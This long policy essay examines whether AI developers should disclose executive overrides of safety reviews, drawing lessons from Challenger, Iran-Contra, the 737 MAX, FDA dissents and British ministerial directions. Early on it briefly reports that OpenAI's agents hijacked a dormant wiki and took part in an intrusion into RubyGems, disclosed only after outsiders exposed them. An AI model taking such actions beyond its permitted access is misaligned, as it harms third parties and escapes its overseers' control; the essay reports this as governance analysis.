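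OpenAI rejected Robinson's account. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can manage and secure, and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. The company also pointed to tighter security in its research systems, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring.

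It had a recent example to support this. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). In November OpenAI wrote that it now demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases. Astra shows that OpenAI will stop a launch when its test results are clear enough, but not what happens when an executive finds the results less convincing than the reviewers do.

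Robinson thinks that new rules are not enough and asks for expertise from other fields and for new science. He was not proposing a disclosure rule, but telling a board about an override before the launch would be a modest backup of the kind he describes, since someone else would then have a chance to catch one executive's mistake.

### Later disclosure when the developer chooses

OpenAI already has a scheme for disclosing some incidents after they happen. It covers misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from the model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, but not overrides. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on September 16, 2026, lets any employee report an incident, and investigators then decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12,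 according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no timetable for complex cases.

These targets suggest that a 30-day deadline for disclosing an override would not be hard to meet. Investigators may need weeks to work out why a model misbehaved, but a company knows about an override the day it happens.

Disclosure can be delayed when there is no deadline, as OpenAI's earlier record shows. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited to report several incidents together, or added them to the system card for a new model. The oldest of the six incidents it published with the framework dated from October 2025, eleven months earlier.

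Some incidents became public only because outsiders found them. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. OpenAI officials knew about the hijacking but chose not to disclose it. After Reuters broke the story, the company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after outsiders had made it public.

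A developer with this much discretion can sincerely conclude that an awkward event falls outside its criteria. The problem would be worse for overrides, because nobody outside a company can observe an executive rejecting a memo, whereas a website's owner can notice a hijacking and a security researcher can trace it. Unless an employee leaks the decision, the public will not know there was anything to disclose. The case for later disclosure therefore depends heavily on the deadline being compulsory.

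### What the public needs to know

On the second view, developers would not have to disclose overrides publicly at all. A company's staff disagree about many things, and customers do not usually expect to hear about it; they want to know what the product might do to them. Suppose tests find that a model helps with 3 in every 100 requests to break into a computer, and the reviewers think that is too many but the executive does not. Customers would learn more from a system card that gives the figure than from a notice that somebody objected, and they could decide for themselves whether 3 in 100 is acceptable.

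Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026, came close to this standard when he asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He would also serve on the board's Safety and Security Committee, Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. A director on that committee can examine disputes that the public never sees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested independent auditors as another way to give outsiders confidence, according to Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'*. An auditor could check in private that a system card matches the evidence the reviewers had.

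The view is most persuasive when the dispute is about how much risk to accept, and less so when the reviewers doubt the evidence. If they objected because they had too little time for their tests, every number in the system card could be correct and readers would still be more confident than they should be. An accurate account of the risks would have to include the reviewers' reservation, though not their names. Most readers can't tell whether even the 3-in-100 figure is alarming, and it would help them to know that the company's own specialists thought it was. So the principle is a better reason to withhold the reviewers' identities than to withhold their opinions.

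### Whether the same grounds rule out private notice

Executives would probably argue first that confidentiality protects frank advice. A reviewer who expects journalists to read a memo may soften it, or exaggerate the danger to avoid blame later, and a manager may stop asking for written advice. Researchers have measured such effects in drug approval, government spending and central banking. Partly for this reason, the American Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold advice that staff gave before a decision, but it gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. It makes sense for a company to draw a similar distinction between the public and its directors. Its reviewers have already told a powerful executive something unwelcome, and most would presumably be glad if the directors read it too. A regulator is a harder case because it may be able to use the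 memo against the company, so lawyers will want to edit the text before anyone sends it.

Trade secrets justify less secrecy than they seem to. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The reviewers' papers may describe training methods or unreleased abilities that qualify. Disclosing only that an executive overruled the reviewers would embarrass the company but would hardly help a rival build anything. Directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so it can tell them without exposing its secrets. Regulators in many industries receive secret formulas and designs under legal protection. A company can reasonably ask for the same protection, and for secure storage, but these requests concern how it tells the regulator, not whether it should.

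Security is the strongest reason not to tell the public early. If reviewers object that a certain phrasing gets past a model's safeguards, publishing the objection gives attackers that phrasing. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, wait for the repair and then publish. The same practice supports private notice of an override before launch and public disclosure after the fix. In the meantime, a company can still announce that its reviewers objected on cybersecurity grounds and withhold the details. OpenAI is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so the company evidently does not regard security as a reason to keep such information from officials.

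The last argument rests on the deference that courts give to business decisions. Under the business judgment rule in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Judges are poorly placed to run a business, and directors who feared a lawsuit over every bad result would take too few risks. An executive might say that a launch decision deserves the same deference, and that publishing the dissent invites people to second-guess the decision in hindsight.

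But the presumption protects directors who informed themselves, which is a reason to tell them about a serious objection. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholder alleged that managers had received warnings about contamination and that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. An AI company whose directors never learn of overrides could face a similar claim.

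The rule is even less help against a regulator. It limits how far courts will second-guess directors on behalf of the company and its shareholders, who chose to invest and can share in the profits when a risk pays off. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model may have no such connection to the company, and a safety regulator exists largely to protect people like them.

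## Can an overseer still act after the event? Evidence from spaceflight, aviation and covert action

The arguments for disclosure before launch and for disclosure afterward rest on opposite assumptions about how much an overseer can still do if it hears late. Three cases from other fields offer some evidence. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers had advised against it, and in the same year the Reagan administration sold missiles to Iran without telling Congress. Three decades later Boeing brought out the 737 MAX, and its regulator did not know of several warnings from Boeing's own staff. None of these cases matches an overridden AI safety review exactly, but in each one somebody overruled an objection, and people with the power to intervene heard too late or not at all.

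### Challenger's last evening

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. Marshall answered to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Aldrich answered to Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, later reconstructed the evening of January 27, 1986, almost minute by minute.

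High winds had stopped that day's launch, and NASA planned to try again the next morning after a night in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C). The forecast alarmed the engineers at Thiokol because cold rubber is stiff and seals slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past a seal and turned the grease behind it jet black.

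Thiokol first raised the problem with Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought the company was asking for a delay and urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to warn Aldrich. Reinartz thought he had heard only questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed to the commission that the decision not to take the matter to Aldrich was his.

A longer call began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

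Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said the decision was now management's and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favor of launching. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night its managers were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

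At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later Reinartz and Mulloy called Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but did not mention the O-rings. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. For more than twelve hours after Thiokol changed its advice, a telephone call to any of them might have stopped the countdown. Once the boosters were burning, nobody could do anything for the crew. NASA could only ground the other shuttles, which did not fly again until September 1988, and redesign the joint. (Aldrich and Moore belonged to the chain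 that decided on the launch, so they were not overseers in the sense used here. But they had an overseer's power to refuse, and they lacked the one fact that might have made them use it.)

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known everything. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said flatly that he would not have launched. People who testify after seven deaths are bound to believe this of themselves. Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it before the accident. He was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but said he would not launch against its advice, so a clear "no" from the contractor probably carried great weight at NASA.

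Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, gave NASA an unclear warning before the Challenger launch, and it did not stop the launch. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell feared that flying pieces would damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At a 9 a.m. meeting with NASA's Arnold Aldrich, one of them said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich did not take this as a request to stop. He polled three NASA officials, who all favoured launching, and went ahead. The ice turned out to have nothing to do with the accident, and the commission found Rockwell's advice too ambiguous to call a recommendation against launch. Still, Aldrich had heard an objection in time and had full power to act on it, but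 it was much weaker than the one Petrone had told his managers to deliver.

### Concealment or routine

One reading of these events is that middle managers hid a known danger from their superiors. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, says the commission concluded, roughly, that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The commission also complained that Marshall tended to contain serious problems and settle them internally.

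The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as a case of misconduct but changed her mind. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. Engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a shuttle came back. They would find some damage, work out a cause, fix it and fly again. A clean flight often followed a bad one, which seemed to confirm the latest fix. Since the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she explained that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to insiders.

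Mulloy's testimony fits her account well. He told the commission that the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management, that the launch had broken no written temperature limit, and that he and his colleagues handled many such problems without involving Aldrich. The night before the launch, he had objected to Thiokol inventing a new limit so late, after 24 successful flights. His testimony is consistent with either concealment or a sincere belief that the matter was closed.

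Which account is right affects what a disclosure rule could have achieved. If Mulloy was concealing a danger, a rule with penalties might have frightened him into reporting it. If Vaughan is right, a duty to report "serious safety concerns" would have changed nothing, because Mulloy did not think he had any. Only a duty triggered by a plain fact, such as the contractor's engineers advising against launch, would have required him to report.

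Even that rule would need careful wording. The override happened inside Thiokol, during the half hour it spent off the line. By the end of the evening Thiokol's official advice was to launch, and NASA took it. A duty to report launches made against the contractor's final recommendation would therefore not have applied. The rule would also have to cover advice that managers reverse without anyone having fixed the fault.

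Vaughan's account also leaves room to doubt that Aldrich and Moore would have acted on a report. They belonged to the same organisation and had seen the same shuttles return safely. Aldrich testified that NASA headquarters and Marshall had discussed the joints at length in the summer of 1985 without going through his office, and flights had continued. But Moore and Aldrich had never seen the engineers' advice, and a blunt refusal to recommend launch is harder to treat as routine than another note about erosion.

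The strongest evidence in the Challenger case for disclosure after launch dates from the summer of 1985. In July, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich, Moore and Thomas knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The first of those flights took off on July 29. If a rule had required Marshall to report each waiver within 30 days of the flight, all three men would have heard of the problem by the end of August, too late for the July flight but five months before Challenger's last launch.

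Grounding the fleet did not stop NASA managers from accepting known faults. In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Managers had seen foam come loose on earlier flights and had come to accept it.

### Iran-Contra and "timely" notice

In January 1986 President Ronald Reagan approved secret sales of American missiles to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. His secretary of state, George Shultz, and his secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, both argued against the sales. Reagan overruled them and on January 17 signed a finding, the formal determination that authorises a covert action. In it, he directed the head of the CIA not to report the operation to Congress until he said otherwise.

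He never said otherwise. Congress learned of the sales after a Lebanese magazine exposed them on November 3, 290 days later, and the CIA's director briefed the intelligence committees on November 21. On November 25, the attorney general announced that officials had passed some of the profits to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua to whom Congress had cut off military aid. By then the United States had shipped Iran 1,000 anti-tank missiles in February and another 500 in October, along with spare parts for other weapons.

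Congress still had considerable powers. It held long public hearings, and an independent prosecutor brought charges against several officials. The exposure also ended the sales. But nobody could recover the missiles that officials had delivered to Iran in 1986 or the money they had sent to the Contras. The effect of earlier notice is less certain. The committees could not have vetoed the operation, and Reagan had already heard the main objections from two of his most senior ministers. But they could have threatened its funding, and they would surely have asked where the profits were going.

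A 1974 act already required the President to report covert actions "in a timely fashion", but did not define the phrase (Congressional Research Service, 2006). In 1980 Congress set up a procedure for telling the committees beforehand, but it kept the phrase for operations that a president had not reported in advance. After the scandal broke, the Justice Department advised that the phrase left the President almost complete freedom to choose when to report, a reading under which even a ten-month delay could be timely.

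Congress tried to narrow the phrase "in a timely fashion". President George H. W. Bush refused to sign a bill in 1990, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later recorded that one of his objections was to how the explanation accompanying the bill treated the phrase. The 1991 compromise kept the phrase in the law without specifying a number of days. Bush wrote in a letter that he expected to give any delayed notice "within a few days", and the members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they understood the phrase the same way. They also conceded that they could not prevent a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer.

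The resulting rule is still in force as the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The President must report a finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may report to only eight congressional leaders, giving written reasons for the limit. Within 180 days, the President must let the other committee members see the finding or explain again why not. A President who gives no prior notice even to the eight must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and state why. A finding may not approve anything that has already happened. Reagan had signed such a retroactive finding in December 1985, to cover an arms shipment that the CIA had already helped to deliver.

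This is an unusually thorough attempt to require advance disclosure while allowing for emergencies, but its weak point is that it sets no numerical deadline. The 1991 understanding would still have been enough in Reagan's case, since notice within a few days of January 17 would have come before the first missiles under the new finding left in February. Notice given after a decision can still arrive before the event, provided that the deadline is counted from the decision and not from the start of the operation.

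### What Boeing did not tell the regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

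The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements of motive deserve some caution, but it quotes dated internal documents for most of the relevant facts.

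The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly it, delegates much of the checking to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about the software switching on repeatedly. Colleagues at Boeing discounted these concerns, and the FAA never heard of them. Faulty sensor readings and repeated activation contributed to both crashes.

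The regulator also lacked the result of a 2012 simulator test, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. Boeing told the House committee that it had no record of sharing those documents with the FAA, because no rule required it to.

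That answer seems to have been correct, and it shows that a duty to disclose overrides would have done little by itself. Nobody in these episodes recommended grounding the aircraft or refusing certification, so there was no formal recommendation to override. A representative asked good questions, but his colleagues explained them away and the process continued.

A company's disclosure can also reach the wrong part of a regulator. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA office that handled pilot training to let it drop MCAS from the flight manual, and the office agreed, unaware of the redesign. The office learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. FAA test pilots in another office had known about it since 2016, because it affected tests they took part in, but they had not passed the information on.

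### When the regulator overrules its own experts

The committee also describes a different failure, in which the information did reach the FAA. Several career officials reported that FAA specialists had found Boeing designs potentially unsafe and in breach of regulations, but FAA managers sided with Boeing. One such dispute concerned lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe that anyone would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report them.

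Earlier disclosure by Boeing would not have helped here, because the FAA already knew everything its specialists knew, and the overseers themselves had overruled them. Only a body above the agency, such as Congress, could have helped, and Congress depended on officials willing to talk to it.

### Five months between two crashes

The period after the Lion Air crash is the closest these cases come to an experiment on late notice. The FAA now knew about MCAS and could ground the aircraft at any time. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive to pilots, but deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. In December it estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019,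 after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

Officials said throughout that they did not have the data to justify a grounding. Over the decades that an airliner stays in service, 15 crashes come to one every few years, so waiting some months may have looked tolerable. It is hard to imagine the same agency certifying a new aircraft with that estimate. The earlier worked calculation predicts this difference when an overseer learns late, since by then airlines on several continents were flying the MAX and had sold tickets for it. The House committee's less charitable explanation is that Boeing had captured its regulator. The two explanations are compatible, and the record is not enough to tell which was at work.

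The FAA already had the power to ground the 737 MAX, but used it only after a second crash. The grounding was effective and lasted twenty months, until Boeing had rewritten MCAS to compare both sensors.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA safety-critical information even about work the FAA has delegated to them. This information covers any system that can change the flight path without a crew command, and any failure the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. Manufacturers must also report later discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The act also prohibits a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with the employees who act for the FAA.

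These duties would have covered the ten-second test and the 2016 redesign. But they apply to facts about the aircraft, not to disagreements about it, so a manufacturer could comply fully without mentioning that its managers had rejected an engineer's advice.

### A late disclosure that worked

Another, less famous FAA case turned out better. Inspector Bobby Boutris had warned for several years about how Southwest Airlines tracked compulsory safety checks, but his supervisor would not let him open a formal investigation. In March 2007 Southwest admitted to the FAA that it had missed inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The supervisor let the aircraft keep flying. They made another 1,451 flights in the nine days before the airline finished its checks, which found cracks in several of them.

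Boutris and a colleague took the matter outside the agency, and the House transportation committee held a hearing in April 2008, more than a year after the flights. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine and begun checking whether other airlines were obeying its safety orders. Those checks led American Airlines to ground its MD-80 jets to work on their wiring and cancel more than 3,000 flights. Although the override came out a year late, it led to inspections across the industry, and no aircraft had crashed in the meantime.

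This outcome was partly luck, because one of the cracked fuselages could have failed during those nine days. The correction also did more to fix the aircraft than to reform the agency. Twelve years later, the same House committee again reported that FAA managers overruled their own specialists.

### Why some late notice came in time

The cases differ less in how late the notice came than in what had happened by the time it did.

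| Case | Harm done before the overseer learned | What it could still stop | Its main difficulty in acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Loss of the crew | Later flights | None, once it knew |
| Iran-Contra | Missiles and money delivered | Further sales | No veto over the President |
| 737 MAX | First crash | The second crash | Airlines already relied on the aircraft |
| Southwest | None | Further missed checks | FAA managers had allowed the flights |

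Whether an overseer can still act after the event depends on whether someone can withdraw the product and how long it takes to do harm. An order can ground a whole fleet of airliners in a day, and the MAX flew for seventeen months before its first crash. If Boeing had told the FAA what its staff had found within even 30 days of the first passenger flight, the regulator would have had well over a year to act. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Washington could not recall the missiles once Iran had them, so time hardly mattered. Released model weights resemble the missiles in this respect, while a model on a developer's own servers is usually closer to the airliner. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a ChatGPT update within days in 2025.

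Dependence on the product, which grows with time, explains much of the FAA's hesitation. Before May 2017 no airline had built a timetable around the MAX, so demanding changes would have inconvenienced Boeing and some customers waiting for aircraft. By the end of 2018 the FAA had to weigh a danger it could not yet fully explain against certain disruption. Southwest's aircraft were just as much in use, but inspections caused little disruption because each aircraft was out of service only briefly. An overseer that learns of a problem late is more likely to act if it can order a repair or a restriction without withdrawing the product altogether.

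The overseer's powers matter most where the other two conditions are already bad. Congress could not have forbidden the sales to Iran even with perfect notice, so telling it on January 18 would only have let it argue and threaten the budget. Aldrich could stop a countdown without anyone's permission, so one telephone call to him before 11:38 might have stopped the launch. The FAA had as much authority over the MAX as Aldrich had over the shuttle, but did not use it for five months.

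## Does disclosure make reviewers less frank? Evidence from drug approval, government spending and central banking

Early notice does little good if reviewers soften their advice because they expect outsiders to read it. Softening can let through more bad launches than overrides do, because it also affects objections that executives would have accepted. Suppose reviewers would correctly object to ten launches a year, and an executive accepts eight objections and overrides two. Without disclosure, eight bad launches are stopped. If the executive must report each override to a board that then stops the launch, and the reviewers stay as frank as before, all ten are stopped. But if fear of the board's attention leads reviewers to withhold three of the ten objections, only seven are stopped, one fewer than without disclosure. On these assumptions, disclosure helps only if it suppresses a smaller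 share of sound objections than executives override.

American drug regulators, British civil servants and American central bankers all work under rules that require overruled advice or internal debate to be disclosed. Only the central banking case allows a good comparison of how people spoke before and after such a rule.

### Published dissent at the FDA

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it must publish any disagreements among its reviewers. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(l)(2), which Congress added in 2007, the agency must post a summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless the document needs redaction. The summary must give the conclusions of every discipline that took part, note disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them, and explain any refusal to concur.

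The wider file, called the action package, contains the other review documents and the senior officials' decision. An official who disagrees with the summary must add a separate review. If the drug's active ingredient is new to the agency, the FDA must publish the file within 30 days of approval. For other drugs, it must do so within 30 days of receiving a third freedom-of-information request for the file.

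The law also gives reviewers some protection. Neither managers nor the reviewer may alter a scientific review once it is final, and the file names the officials who took part in the decision only if they consent. The FDA can still withhold trade secrets and other material exempt under freedom-of-information law.

This is later disclosure with a short deadline, since a company can start selling a drug as soon as the FDA approves it. The duty covers only approvals, so if reviewers favour a drug and their superiors reject it, this provision does not make the dispute public.

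### Eteplirsen

The best-known dispute under the rule concerned eteplirsen, a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease destroys muscle and kills most patients by the age of 30. Patients lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres, and the drug is meant to help some of them produce it. The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" if a laboratory measure suggests a drug is reasonably likely to benefit patients, before anyone has shown that it does.

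Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office responsible for the drug, thought dystrophin would have to reach about 10% of its normal level to help. The agency's analysis of samples from one trial had found 0.93%, BioPharma Dive reported. Janet Woodcock, Unger's superior and the director of the FDA's drug centre, rejected that threshold. She thought even a small increase was reasonably likely to help, and decided to approve the drug.

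Unger appealed her decision on July 18 (Unger 2016, *Agency Scientific Dispute*). According to RAPS's *Sarepta wins controversial FDA approval*, he wrote that the reviewers in neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology all thought Sarepta had not shown that the drug worked at the dose studied. His own office thought the same, and the head of the Office of New Drugs had told him he agreed. The appeal went to a disputes board chaired by Luciana Borio, the agency's acting chief scientist. She reported on it to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, on August 8, and she too opposed approval (Borio 2016, *Summary Review*).

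In his September 16 ruling, Califf deferred to Woodcock because he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Three days later Woodcock approved the drug over the objections of reviewers and senior staff, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*, and the trade press reported the dispute the same day. On November 4, 46 days after approval, Clinical Research News' *FDA Officials* (2016) reported on more memos that had been newly posted, so some of the file may have missed the 30-day limit.

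The FDA required Sarepta to run another trial, which missed its original deadline. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018. So it remained unclear for years whether Unger or Woodcock was right about the drug's benefit.

Unger's conduct suggests that disclosure need not make reviewers less frank. On September 14, when he had almost certainly lost, he wrote to Califf that Woodcock's conclusion had "no scientific basis" and that the regulatory record should reflect this, according to BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*. The prospect of later readers seems to have made him blunter. The quarrel also did not obviously ruin working relationships in the office. Califf said that November that the officials were still working together and were "not adversaries", according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's aftermath FDA staff still working together Califf says*, though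 he had an interest in saying so. The lead reviewer had recently left the agency, as Lincoln Daily News' *The FDA's lead reviewer, Dr. Ronald Farkas, recently quit the agency* noted, but people leave the FDA for many reasons.

Unger was also a senior official with a formal right of appeal. A junior reviewer who decided against writing such a memo would leave no record, so one blunt memo can't show how many others went unwritten.

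### Later disputes at the FDA

FDA reviewers' later behaviour is better evidence. In June 2023 Peter Marks, then head of the centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, approved Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for the same disease, against his reviewers' advice. A year later he overruled them again to widen its use. Both times the reviewers had put their objections in writing, although the eteplirsen case had given them good reason to expect that those objections would be published.

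In 2025 two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and Sarepta stopped supplying it to patients in that condition. The reviewers had mainly doubted that the treatment worked, so the deaths do not by themselves prove them right. Their dissent had been public for months by then, but publication gave no one new power to act on it and did not keep the treatment from those patients.

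In 2025, Vinay Prasad, who succeeded Marks, also overruled FDA staff, this time by rejecting the broad use of two Covid-19 vaccines that agency scientists had supported. The FDA later released the memos. This is not an override as defined here, because the reviewers wanted the wider release, but it is another case of staff stating in writing a view that their superior did not share.

These cases suggest that experts can keep putting objections in writing for years under a rule that requires their publication. This applies only partly to AI companies. FDA reviewers are civil servants whom managers cannot easily dismiss, and the law stops managers from rewriting their final reviews. A company's safety reviewers usually have neither protection. They may also own shares in the company whose launch they are judging, whereas FDA rules generally forbid drug reviewers from owning shares in drug makers.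 A developer that copied the 48-hour deadline without the ban on altering reviews would leave out the more important rule.

### When a minister must sign

In the British government, a senior official's objection can force a minister to take responsibility in writing. A department's top official, usually called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four tests for a proposal:

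- **Regularity:** it has a legal basis, parliamentary authority and a budget.
- **Propriety:** it meets the standards of public conduct and Parliament's expectations.
- **Value for money:** it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out properly and on time.

If a proposal fails a test, the official first looks for a way to change it. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to proceed, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The official then obeys it "without further ado".

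The official must promptly send the papers to the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, the Treasury's Officer of Accounts, the committee that follows the department's work, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. The official must also promptly publish the request and the direction, unless the public interest requires confidentiality. If it does, the same four recipients still get the papers, along with an explanation of when the need for secrecy should end. The official government summary, *Public spending the accountability framework*, says "as soon as possible", but neither document gives a number of days. HM Treasury updated its rules in April 2026, but the change note reproduced by govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks edits to government pages, lists no change to the procedure for directions.

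The minister gives the direction before the official carries out the disputed proposal, but the official doesn't have to tell Parliament until the direction has been given. Whether the committees hear in time to object depends on how quickly the official sends the papers and how quickly the money is paid out.

A direction can involve little hostility, as a case from April 2025 shows. The owners of British Steel planned to close its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and the government wanted to take control before the furnaces cooled, because they would then be hard or impossible to restart. Gareth Davies, the permanent secretary at the business department, agreed with the government's plan. Markson (2025) reports in *British Steel* that Davies found the plan passed the tests of regularity and propriety, but that he lacked the evidence to say it was feasible or good value. Davies stressed that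 he was not calling it unfeasible or poor value.

His minister gave the order on April 12, the day of the request, and Parliament passed emergency legislation the same day. The Department for Business and Trade published the letters in *British Steel* (2025) on April 29, so "promptly" meant 17 days after the government had acted. When a deadline prevents proper tests, a safety reviewer could use similar wording, such as "I cannot confirm that this is safe", which is easier to write than "this is dangerous" and may be more accurate.

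Officials also use the procedure when the spending concerns a colleague. In February 2026 Cat Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, asked Keir Starmer, then prime minister, for a direction on severance pay for Chris Wormald, the departing head of the civil service. She wrote that she could not conclude whether the sum was value for money, according to LBC's *Starmer’s former Cabinet Secretary gets biggest-ever civil service severance of £860,000*. The government published those letters too.

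### Why officials hold back

The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 104 ministerial directions between 1990 and April 2024, or about three a year. The number varies widely from year to year. Ministers issued seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, most of the 2020 ones about help for businesses during the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. Confidential directions may add to the total. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked the Treasury whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, and the Treasury replied that it does not publish such information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

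Since April 2011 the government has presumed that it will publish directions, which it had no general duty to do before. Its own list, *Ministerial Directions*, then shows none until 2015. Directions averaged three a year, so a gap that long is unlikely to be chance, and it may reflect a chilling effect. But a coalition government committed to cutting spending had taken office in 2010, so officials probably had fewer expensive schemes to object to. Directions also became more frequent after 2017 under the same presumption, which suggests that any chilling effect was either temporary or weaker than the pressure of events.

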